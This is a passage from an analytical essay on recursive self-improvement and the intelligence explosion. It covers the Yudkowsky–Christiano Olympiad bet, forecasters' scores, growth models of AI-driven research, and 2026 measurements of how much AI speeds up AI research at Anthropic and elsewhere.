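Ngo also thought that Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky conceded that he had not foreseen how far developers would get without it by using far more computing power. He described his argument as correct but about the wrong subject. He said he had always claimed that self-improvement would carry an advanced AI much further, not that it was the route to human-level generality. Ngo replied that applying such an argument to the real future also assumes that nothing else will make it irrelevant, and Yudkowsky agreed. Yudkowsky's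 account of what he had always claimed fits the 2008 debate better than it fits *Singularity Analysis*, which guessed that a self-improving program would rise sharply from below the human level. The claim that an advanced AI would improve itself explosively has not been refuted, because no AI has yet clearly been advanced enough to test it.

In a later dialogue, Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for experiments whose results they would predict differently. Yudkowsky could not recall making any particular predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI could do before AGI, and said that under his view of AI he would not expect to know. Ngo suggested giving people an economics textbook for a month and then testing them against GPT-3. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had learned from different material. He also thought a later model might hold its own in a debate with an economics professor and still be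 unable to do science, so even that result would not have counted against his view.

His casual remarks are easier to grade. In the first dialogue he expected AGI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars, though he later said only that this would not surprise him. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the original remark was wrong. He also said he would not be surprised by online anime companions with impressively humanlike conversation, and xAI released one in 2025. That remark was right, but a forecaster who says only that something would not surprise him can hardly be proved wrong.

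### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky did find a testable disagreement with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students with six problems worth 7 points each. After an exchange in November 2021, Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet credibility, measured in bits, on whether an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold at that contest under the usual time limits. Christiano put the probability at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano eventually treated as exactly 16%.

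| Result | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Shift in the odds | Probability of Yudkowsky's view, from an even start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky (1 bit) | 67% |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano (about 1/8 bit) | 48% |

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 out of 42. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. He reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) that Google's model solved the same five problems. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) points out that Google worked officially with the IMO but OpenAI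 did not, so outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for many details.

It was debatable whether the results met the terms. Christiano had borrowed them from a project called the IMO Grand Challenge, which required developers to release the AI publicly before the contest, and neither company did so. But Yudkowsky had objected to that rule in advance, and his 16% applied only to the technical capability. The two had also mentioned different deadlines. On the prediction market Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* page, Christiano explained that he had meant an AI built before the contest rather than by the end of 2025. The July results met both deadlines. Manifold had promised to resolve the question as "yes" if either man acknowledged a success, and did so after Christiano confirmed one.

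Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should therefore move to 67% for Yudkowsky's, and someone who had given it 10% should move to 18%. Even this update assumes that each man's number followed from his general view of AI. Christiano wrote that he was mostly testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and later added that neither of them had particularly careful views. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the numbers reflect the general views, and that otherwise both views imply 12%. Yudkowsky's view then implies a 13% chance of gold and Christiano's an 11% chance, and someone who started at 50% should move only to 54%. One reader thought that an update factor of about 1.05 was more sensible than 2, and Christiano largely agreed that doubling Yudkowsky's weight would be unreasonable.

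It would take many such bets to settle much. If 16% were the correct figure every time, each bet would provide, on average, only 0.05 bits of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, so he would need about 20 to gain one bit.

Luck also affected the result. The cut-off for gold was exactly 35 points, so one point less would have meant silver, and Christiano had said nobody would get credit for a silver. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. When Christiano published the terms, a member of another olympiad's jury warned him that on an exam like the one in 2015, a specialised program might score 35 points without coming close to solving problem 6.

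Christiano had separately given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, normally problem 6. Marcus reports in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that in 2025 both models scored 0 on it and only 6 of the 630 contestants solved it completely. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which took up to three days on some problems, had solved problem 6 in 2024. But Christiano's rules substituted problem 3 if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as was the case that year, and AlphaProof did not solve problem 3. The event he thought unlikely therefore did not happen, partly because of that rule. Yudkowsky had given no probability for it, so it can't be used to compare their forecasts.

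Christiano had also said in advance that if an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a sudden jump to very powerful AI, from 30% to 50%, or somewhat less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. Going from 30% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 2.3, so he must have thought gold about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in any other. Because he had given gold an 8% chance, a failure to win it should have lowered his 30% to about 28%.

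Few people in these debates have committed themselves so clearly before a result. Still, Christiano's link between a mathematics contest and a hard takeoff is his own judgement, and nobody has tested it. The medals are also not an example of recursive self-improvement, because people designed and ran the training of the systems that won them.

### Panels and scenarios

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question about an Olympiad gold to AI experts and to superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The table shows their scores alongside those of Christiano and Yudkowsky. Each score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to gold by 2025.

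| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | −2.6 |
| The institute's AI experts | 8.6% | −3.5 |
| Christiano | 8% | −3.6 |
| The institute's superforecasters | 2.3% | −5.4 |

Someone who had said 50% would have scored −1 and beaten them all. The forecasters disagreed about much else, but they were all surprised in the same direction. Always saying 50% is still a bad habit, since it scores worse than 8% whenever the unlikely event doesn't happen. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, on a forecast he made in 2021 for Steinhardt, his doctoral adviser. Wei predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022.

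*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, by contrast overestimated the pace of progress. In it, AI takes over most AI research within about two years. Members of the team graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the quantities they could measure had been about two-thirds as fast as the scenario implied. Like Kurzweil, they graded their own predictions, but their assessment was much less favorable.

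Most of these forecasts do not bear on self-improvement. A medal or a benchmark score shows what developers have achieved, and Hanson could accept all of these forecasts without expecting a sudden takeoff. *AI 2027* does make one forecast about the loop that Good and Yudkowsky described, predicting that by early 2026 the leading company's algorithms would be improving 50% faster with the help of its AI than they would have without it. This forecast has a date and a number, but grading it requires estimating how fast the company would have progressed without its AI, which no benchmark measures.

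## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

In 2026 several economists and AI evaluators set out to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which anyone grading that forecast in *AI 2027* would need to know. They asked how much faster research goes when slightly better AI systems do part of it, and how large that effect must be for progress to keep speeding up by itself.

### Rival definitions

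In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that everyone uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean feedback from what models can do to how models improve, but that people disagree about how much feedback it takes. Some, including Elon Musk, count any feedback, while others count only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use the term only when AI does the whole job of improving models without people.

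Whether an event counts as RSI depends on which of these definitions is used. AlphaEvolve's 1% reduction in the training time of Gemini models was RSI on the loosest definition but not on Favaro and Clark's, because people ran the project. No single measurement could show whether it belonged to a process that grows faster than exponentially. An announcement that RSI has begun can therefore be true without providing much support for Good's intelligence explosion.

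In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) do not use the term "intelligence explosion" in their calculations. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", which is progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. This excludes any acceleration that a company buys by hiring people and installing chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time, a much stronger condition than Good needed to claim that machines would leave people behind.

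### When feedback makes growth accelerate

Their starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computation a developer needs to train a model to a given standard. By one such measure, the time it takes to reach the performance of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, A rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Let L be research effort. Apart from a constant, the model is

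growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

where the growth rate is proportional, like an interest rate. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. Economists usually put it at 1 or less, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If L stays fixed, growth slows down as A rises.

Now suppose AI does the research. If better software reduces the computing power needed to run AI as well as to train it, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L doubles too. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and it rises only if r = λ/β is greater than 1. (This r is different from the ratio of successive gains in the simple model of Yudkowsky's 1998 argument, although 1 is the dividing line for both.) In the table, β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

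| λ | r | Effect of each doubling of A on the growth rate | Time taken by the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | Rises by 15% | About 3½ months |
| 1 | 1 | None | 1 year |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Falls by 34% | 42 years |

A λ of 1.2 is higher than economists would normally allow, but it keeps the arithmetic simple, and growth would also accelerate with a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5. In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. In the last row, progress nearly stops even though AI does all the research and the feedback is real, so fully automating AI research is not enough to produce an explosion.

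### Estimates of r

If A and L have both grown steadily for some time, r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L, so researchers can estimate it from historical data. Using the number of published papers to represent research effort gives central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty is so large that the estimates, taken together, range from below 1 to above it. Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. For example, language models depend on a technique called residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, so counting only papers about language misses some of the work behind these models.

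Another approach uses figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software in general roughly tripled. Computing seems to account for about two-thirds of research spending. If computing is given that weight and staff the remaining third, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year and r is 0.96.

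Both approaches need a correction, because AI can supply researchers but not the chips they need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, leaving 10% for the final training of its products. If two-thirds of research effort comes from computing power and one-third from labour, doubling the number of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips multiplies effort by 2^(1/3), a 26% increase, and r falls by two-thirds. The OpenAI estimate drops from 0.96 to 0.32. An uncorrected estimate would have to be above 3 to stay above 1 after the correction, and none of the central estimates is that high.

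The correction could be too harsh or too lenient. A very good researcher may learn as much from one experiment as a mediocre researcher learns from ten, so better AI would make up for some of the missing chips. But if every advance needs a fixed amount of experimental computing, adding researchers will eventually have no effect, whatever the value of r. We can't tell from historical data which is right, because staff and computing power have grown together.

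Experiments could separate them. A company could give its research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and see how much their progress differed. It could also vary the amount of AI labour while keeping the computing for experiments fixed, or ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Other proposed experiments would test how much software progress is really progress in data, and whether methods that work in small models also work in large ones. That last experiment is expensive because it requires a training run at the largest scale.

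Scale matters because some improvements help only large models. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 10 while A rises from 5 to 10, capability doubles from 50 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. In that case, automated researchers could keep finding better algorithms for years, but capability would not rise until training used more computing power.

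### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether the feedback is already strong enough. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one scale. Multiplying training computation by ten has historically added about 15 points. They assume that a tenfold gain in software efficiency would do the same.

They also assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so that a tripling of effort goes with a tripling of efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, tripling efficiency must in turn triple effort. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index, so each point has to raise research effort by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research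 15% more productive.

The evidence on actual productivity is thin. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would require about a ninefold gain over the same range.

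People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, which strengthens their conclusion that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period. However, 9% per point is an average, and the effect may be growing. If half of the fourfold gain had come from the last four points, each of those points would have been worth about 19%.

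The threshold also depends on how fast software has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. Some cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The table shows the threshold recalculated for four of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with their other figures unchanged.

| What the estimate covers | Growth in software efficiency per year | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
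|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 42% |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 18% |
| Pretraining (the estimate they use) | 3-fold | 15% |
| All stages of development | 10-fold | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9% per point would be enough. The same survey result can therefore place Anthropic above or below the threshold, depending on the assumption about software. Anyone who cites the result as evidence that no explosion is under way should also state that assumption.

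Their paper suggests another way to estimate the effect, which supports their verdict more clearly. Older data imply that an extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. For that point to raise total research effort by 15%, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI. No company publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. But it is rising very quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

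A company could obtain the missing measurement of how much each new model speeds up research by randomly assigning successive models to different teams and comparing the teams' output. If output normally varied between teams by about 50%, the company would need around 175 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 15% difference. That is a lot of teams, but repeating smaller experiments with each new model would gradually build up evidence.

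### The time each round takes

In the growth model, A reaches infinity by a definite date whenever r is above 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that this result comes from treating improvement as continuous. In practice, developers work in rounds. They design a model, train it, test it, and only then use it to help design the next one. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite at that date, however large the gains are.

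A can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink quickly enough for their lengths to add up to a finite total. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on take 2 years altogether, but the total for rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. The size of the gains matters little, because adding just 1 to A in each round is enough if the total is finite. If the total is infinite, A is still finite at any given time, even if every round multiplies it by an enormous factor.

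Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. Developers can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. He concludes that growth may well become faster than exponential for a while, then settle into a very fast exponential once rounds can't get any shorter.

Growth in A could still be alarming even if A never becomes infinite. Suppose that A doubles in each round, that the rounds take 24 months, 12, 6, 3 and 1½, and that no round can be shorter than a month. After less than four years, A would be doubling every month, which is a factor of 4,096 per year. Even a tenfold increase in the pace of research, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress each year. Refuting the claim that A will become infinite therefore refutes little of what people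 were worried about.

Ord's result also means that a few months of measurements can't confirm or rule out that a process will reach infinity, because that depends on its whole future course. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, with the pattern continuing forever, is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord still counts a measured return above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and a return below 1 as some evidence against one. He recommends that companies report how long each round takes, since they presumably already have this information.

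Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplifying feedback. He calculates a reproduction number, similar to the multiplication factor k in a nuclear reactor. Suppose a small gain in capability could make research 10% more productive, but only 60% of this benefit gets through testing and into the next model. If the same gain also makes further progress 8% harder, the reproduction number is 6/8, or 0.75. This is below the threshold of 1, so the effect dies away over successive models. In Burtsev's basic model, a bigger budget speeds up progress without changing this number. A company could therefore advance very fast with weak feedback, and another could cross the threshold without looking any different at first.

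The reproduction number can also be above 1 for a whole industry when it is below 1 for every company. If each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 by learning from the other's, together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. In 2008 Hanson used the leakage of ideas as an argument against one project outgrowing the world, and it is still a good argument. But in Burtsev's model, leakage can help start an explosion that no single company owns.

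### What companies and evaluators have measured

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people take to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In METR's figures from January 2026, the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. Horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. A revision in March lowered some recent values by up to 20%. By May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

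Both feedback and far higher company spending on computing and staff would be expected to produce the faster doubling, so the trend cannot show which is responsible. An infinite time horizon would not be an intelligence explosion either. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails, which goes to infinity when the failure rate reaches zero. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's collection, but might still be poor at everything else.

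Anthropic has tried to measure the automation of research more directly by estimating the share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads". In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company put this share at 26%, up from below 1% in February. The company also published other measures of the pace of AI development. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

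The share of research work that Claude does is not a direct measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also assists with work that people lead, or smaller, because the tasks it leads may not have been delaying the research.

The best evidence so far on the speed of AI progress came out on 5 November 2026, after METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside, with access to staff and to results for unreleased models. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, the researchers used the company's index of benchmark results to estimate that capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Growth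 in computing power did not explain the change. The researchers attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though they were very unsure of that share.

If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it would by itself have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is roughly in line with the 50% speedup that *AI 2027* predicted for early 2026, although METR measured the capabilities of models and the prediction was about algorithms. In its system cards, which are its published reports on model safety, Anthropic tests for a sustained twofold acceleration. A twofold acceleration is well within METR's interval, so we can't tell from the data whether Anthropic has reached that level, and one year is a short time for judging whether an acceleration is sustained.

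A twofold acceleration of AI research could also be a one-time gain rather than a self-sustaining one. To find out, METR would have to measure how much, if at all, the next generation of models sped up research again, after allowing for new chips and staff.

METR's researchers listed several other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. AI was mostly assisting people at Anthropic, with some signs that it might soon make important contributions by itself. In informal polls, some employees guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which is more than the ninefold gain in the earlier calculation. But newer models presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would raise the required gain too.

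Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He promised a report with the company's own analysis. His reasons are understandable, but they become stronger as the feedback does, so the evidence may become harder to see as it becomes more important.

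Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced research abilities for internal use. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The interviews can't establish which group is better informed, because company researchers see more of the evidence but also have more reason to believe in their product, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

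### Agents on unfinished research questions

Benchmarks mostly test whether an AI can improve a number someone else has chosen. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do more open-ended work. They found two teams whose papers were under review for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. They gave the central question of each paper to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The two teams then graded the agents' papers as they would review a NeurIPS submission.

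The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They proposed ideas similar to the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them the work was not good enough, they added caveats. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own software, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

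Two papers is a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. They had also spent months on the question, so the grades don't show how well people would have done in six days. Ordinary blind review would have removed the bias but added a lot of noise. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues have released what they can so that other experts can judge the work themselves.

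Anthropic found evidence on the other side when it compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. But a series of good next steps may not make a good project. Neither agent in Kirgis and colleagues' trial fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours.

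Cunningham and colleagues expect growth to come in spurts if AI remains much better at engineering than at choosing questions. The parts of the work that AI could not improve would limit the total gain, as they did when AlphaEvolve sped up a single kernel. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stop, and during the spurt it would be hard to distinguish from the start of a larger acceleration.

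### The critics, and what absence shows

Thorstad would not be surprised by a spurt in which progress in AI speeds up further progress, and he accepts that this may already have happened at some point. He denies that it will continue while intelligence grows a thousandfold. David Chalmers had argued that small differences in ability make large differences in what people design, comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He also recalls a 1960 model of world population, which had been growing faster than exponentially. The model predicted that population would reach infinity in 2026, but growth slowed.

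His other reasons for doubt correspond to parts of the growth model. Ideas become harder to find, which the model represents with β. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, chips are running into physical limits, and exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

Thorstad's argument that ideas become harder to find is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how much harder they become. His main example is Moore's Law. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose 18-fold. But chips doubled about 21 times in those years, so each doubling needed only about 14% more effort than the last. In the growth model, that is an r of about 5. If chips could have done the research on chips, diminishing returns of this size would not have stopped an explosion. Limits on factories, money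 and physics might well have stopped one, and these figures don't weaken those parts of his case.

Yudkowsky pointed out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the argument from chess ratings depends on the scale. Ord adds that using a quantity or its logarithm makes no difference to whether growth reaches infinity, because if one does, the other does at the same moment.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) counts "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good's article, and he thinks this absence should make people more sceptical. He adds that AI has improved smoothly as companies spent more. Between 2021 and 2025, annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6 while spending on research rose.

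The MMLU figures are poor evidence because scores can't go above 100%. A model that already gets 90% can gain at most 10 more points, however fast it is improving. The count of zero is correct, but both believers and sceptics expected it for most of those sixty years, when no machine could do any AI research. Its value as evidence depends on how confident the believers were about recent years.

Suppose a believer had given a self-sustaining explosion a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026, and a sceptic had given it no chance. If it doesn't happen, someone who started undecided between them should lower their confidence in the believer's view from 50% to 47%. If the believer had said 80%, that confidence should fall to 17%. The lack of an explosion is therefore strong evidence against people who confidently predicted an early one, but very weak evidence against those who gave no date.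 It will become stronger evidence with each year that AI does a large share of the research and progress does not keep accelerating.

El Louadi also wrote in November 2025 that no acceleration had appeared, but METR estimates that one began at Anthropic the month before. He could reply, correctly, that people were still directing the work, but his claim that there was no acceleration may already be out of date. Thorstad's view is much harder to refute because he allows for local acceleration. One year of fast growth doesn't refute it, just as sixty years without an intelligence explosion don't refute the belief that one will happen.

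A forecast with a date is harder for either side to reinterpret later. In a survey METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would become three times as fast by 2029. If this happens, it will favour the experts' forecast by 2.5 to 1, and if it doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters' by about 1.15 to 1. But a threefold acceleration that then levelled off would be the kind of growth Thorstad expects.
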